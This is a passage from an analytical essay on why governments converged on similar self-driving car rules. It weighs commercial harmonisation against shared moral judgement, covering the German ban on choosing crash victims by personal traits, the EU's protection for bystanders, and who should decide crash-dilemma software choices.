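Governments may have adopted similar rules because they share moral judgements, or because manufacturers want to sell the same car everywhere. There is good evidence for the commercial explanation. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that differing national rules had worried manufacturers. François Guichard, a UN official who worked on the new rules, told Xinhua that they matter most because they replace differing national rules with a common framework. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association,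 wants a single EU-wide operating permit to make the market more competitive (*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, 2026).

The rules are most alike where differences would cost manufacturers most, as we would expect if trade were the main cause of the similarity. Preparing different tests, data recorders and safety documents for each country would cost a company a lot of money without necessarily making its cars safer. The Commission's 2026 amendment also changed several EU definitions to match the UN's.

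Trade explains the ban on using personal characteristics less well. The technical explanation looks stronger at first because, as Hölzer points out, current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, or always count how many people are present. A manufacturer gives up nothing by accepting a ban on using information its cars don't have, so its acceptance is weak evidence that it shares the moral judgement behind the ban.

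The German commission had a moral reason for its ban, which it took partly from a 2006 ruling of the Federal Constitutional Court. The court had held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat those sacrificed as mere instruments. The ban would therefore still apply if cameras became good enough to tell a doctor from a homeless person. It also matches what most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted for gender, fitness and status.

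The EU's sentence on personal characteristics is almost a translation of the German one from a year earlier, so their agreement is not evidence that two governments reached the same judgement independently. The EU may have copied the sentence because the Commission and the member states found it morally convincing, or because Germany's was the only such law in Europe and German manufacturers were already preparing to follow it.

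The EU's protection for people outside the car is better evidence of a moral judgement. It isn't in the German law, and it goes against what car buyers told Bonnefon and colleagues they wanted. A government that cared only about sales would have had little reason to add it. The demand that the cars reduce harm also has moral support well beyond the industry. Bonnefon and colleagues wrote that everyone agrees the cars ought to save lives, and quoted the German commission's first two rules as an example.

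Shared moral judgement therefore seems to explain the rules' broad aims and the ban on discrimination, while trade better explains why so many governments now ask for the same safety documents. Neither explanation suggests that governments agree about the case of the bystander on the pavement.

### Did consensus have to come first?

None of these governments waited for agreement on a moral theory, or even on every crash dilemma. This shows that governments can write usable rules without such agreement, though it doesn't show that they were right to go ahead, since governments can make the same mistake together. A utilitarian can support the careful-driver standard because it prevents deaths, and a Kantian because it limits the danger that one person may impose on another. This makes the standard an incompletely theorised agreement, and it has spread between countries with very different political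 traditions.

In some places, narrower agreement did come before the rules. Before Germany's Parliament legislated, the German commission had agreed that the cars must reduce harm and must not choose victims by personal features. If its members had disagreed about whether the cars needed to be safer than human drivers, Germany would have had no obvious standard for licensing them. Brändle and Schmidt's argument for a ban in such circumstances would then have been much stronger.

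When a rule leaves a choice open, the car's software still determines what the car does. One German manufacturer might program its cars to consider the number of potential victims, while another might not. Both might comply with the 2021 law, and passengers and pedestrians would probably never know which approach a car used. Kriebitz and colleagues argue that companies lack the moral legitimacy to make such choices, and that a public body should make them.

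The public has had little part in these choices so far. Bonnefon, quoted by Paulo and colleagues, did not object to trusting well-informed specialists on the German commission, but regretted that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed." The citizens' debates of 2018 and 2019 came after the commission had reported, and mostly dealt with other questions. Elected parliaments approved the German and British laws, which gives those laws more legitimacy than a company's private decision. The EU and UN rules depend more on officials unknown to most voters.

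Governments could reduce this problem without delaying the cars. The German commission wanted an independent public agency to study crashes and draw general lessons from them. Such an agency could also require each manufacturer to disclose how its software treats jaywalkers and whether it considers the number of potential victims, then publish the answers. Parliament could then decide which differences between companies to allow, and people could argue against a company's choice before a crash drew attention to it.
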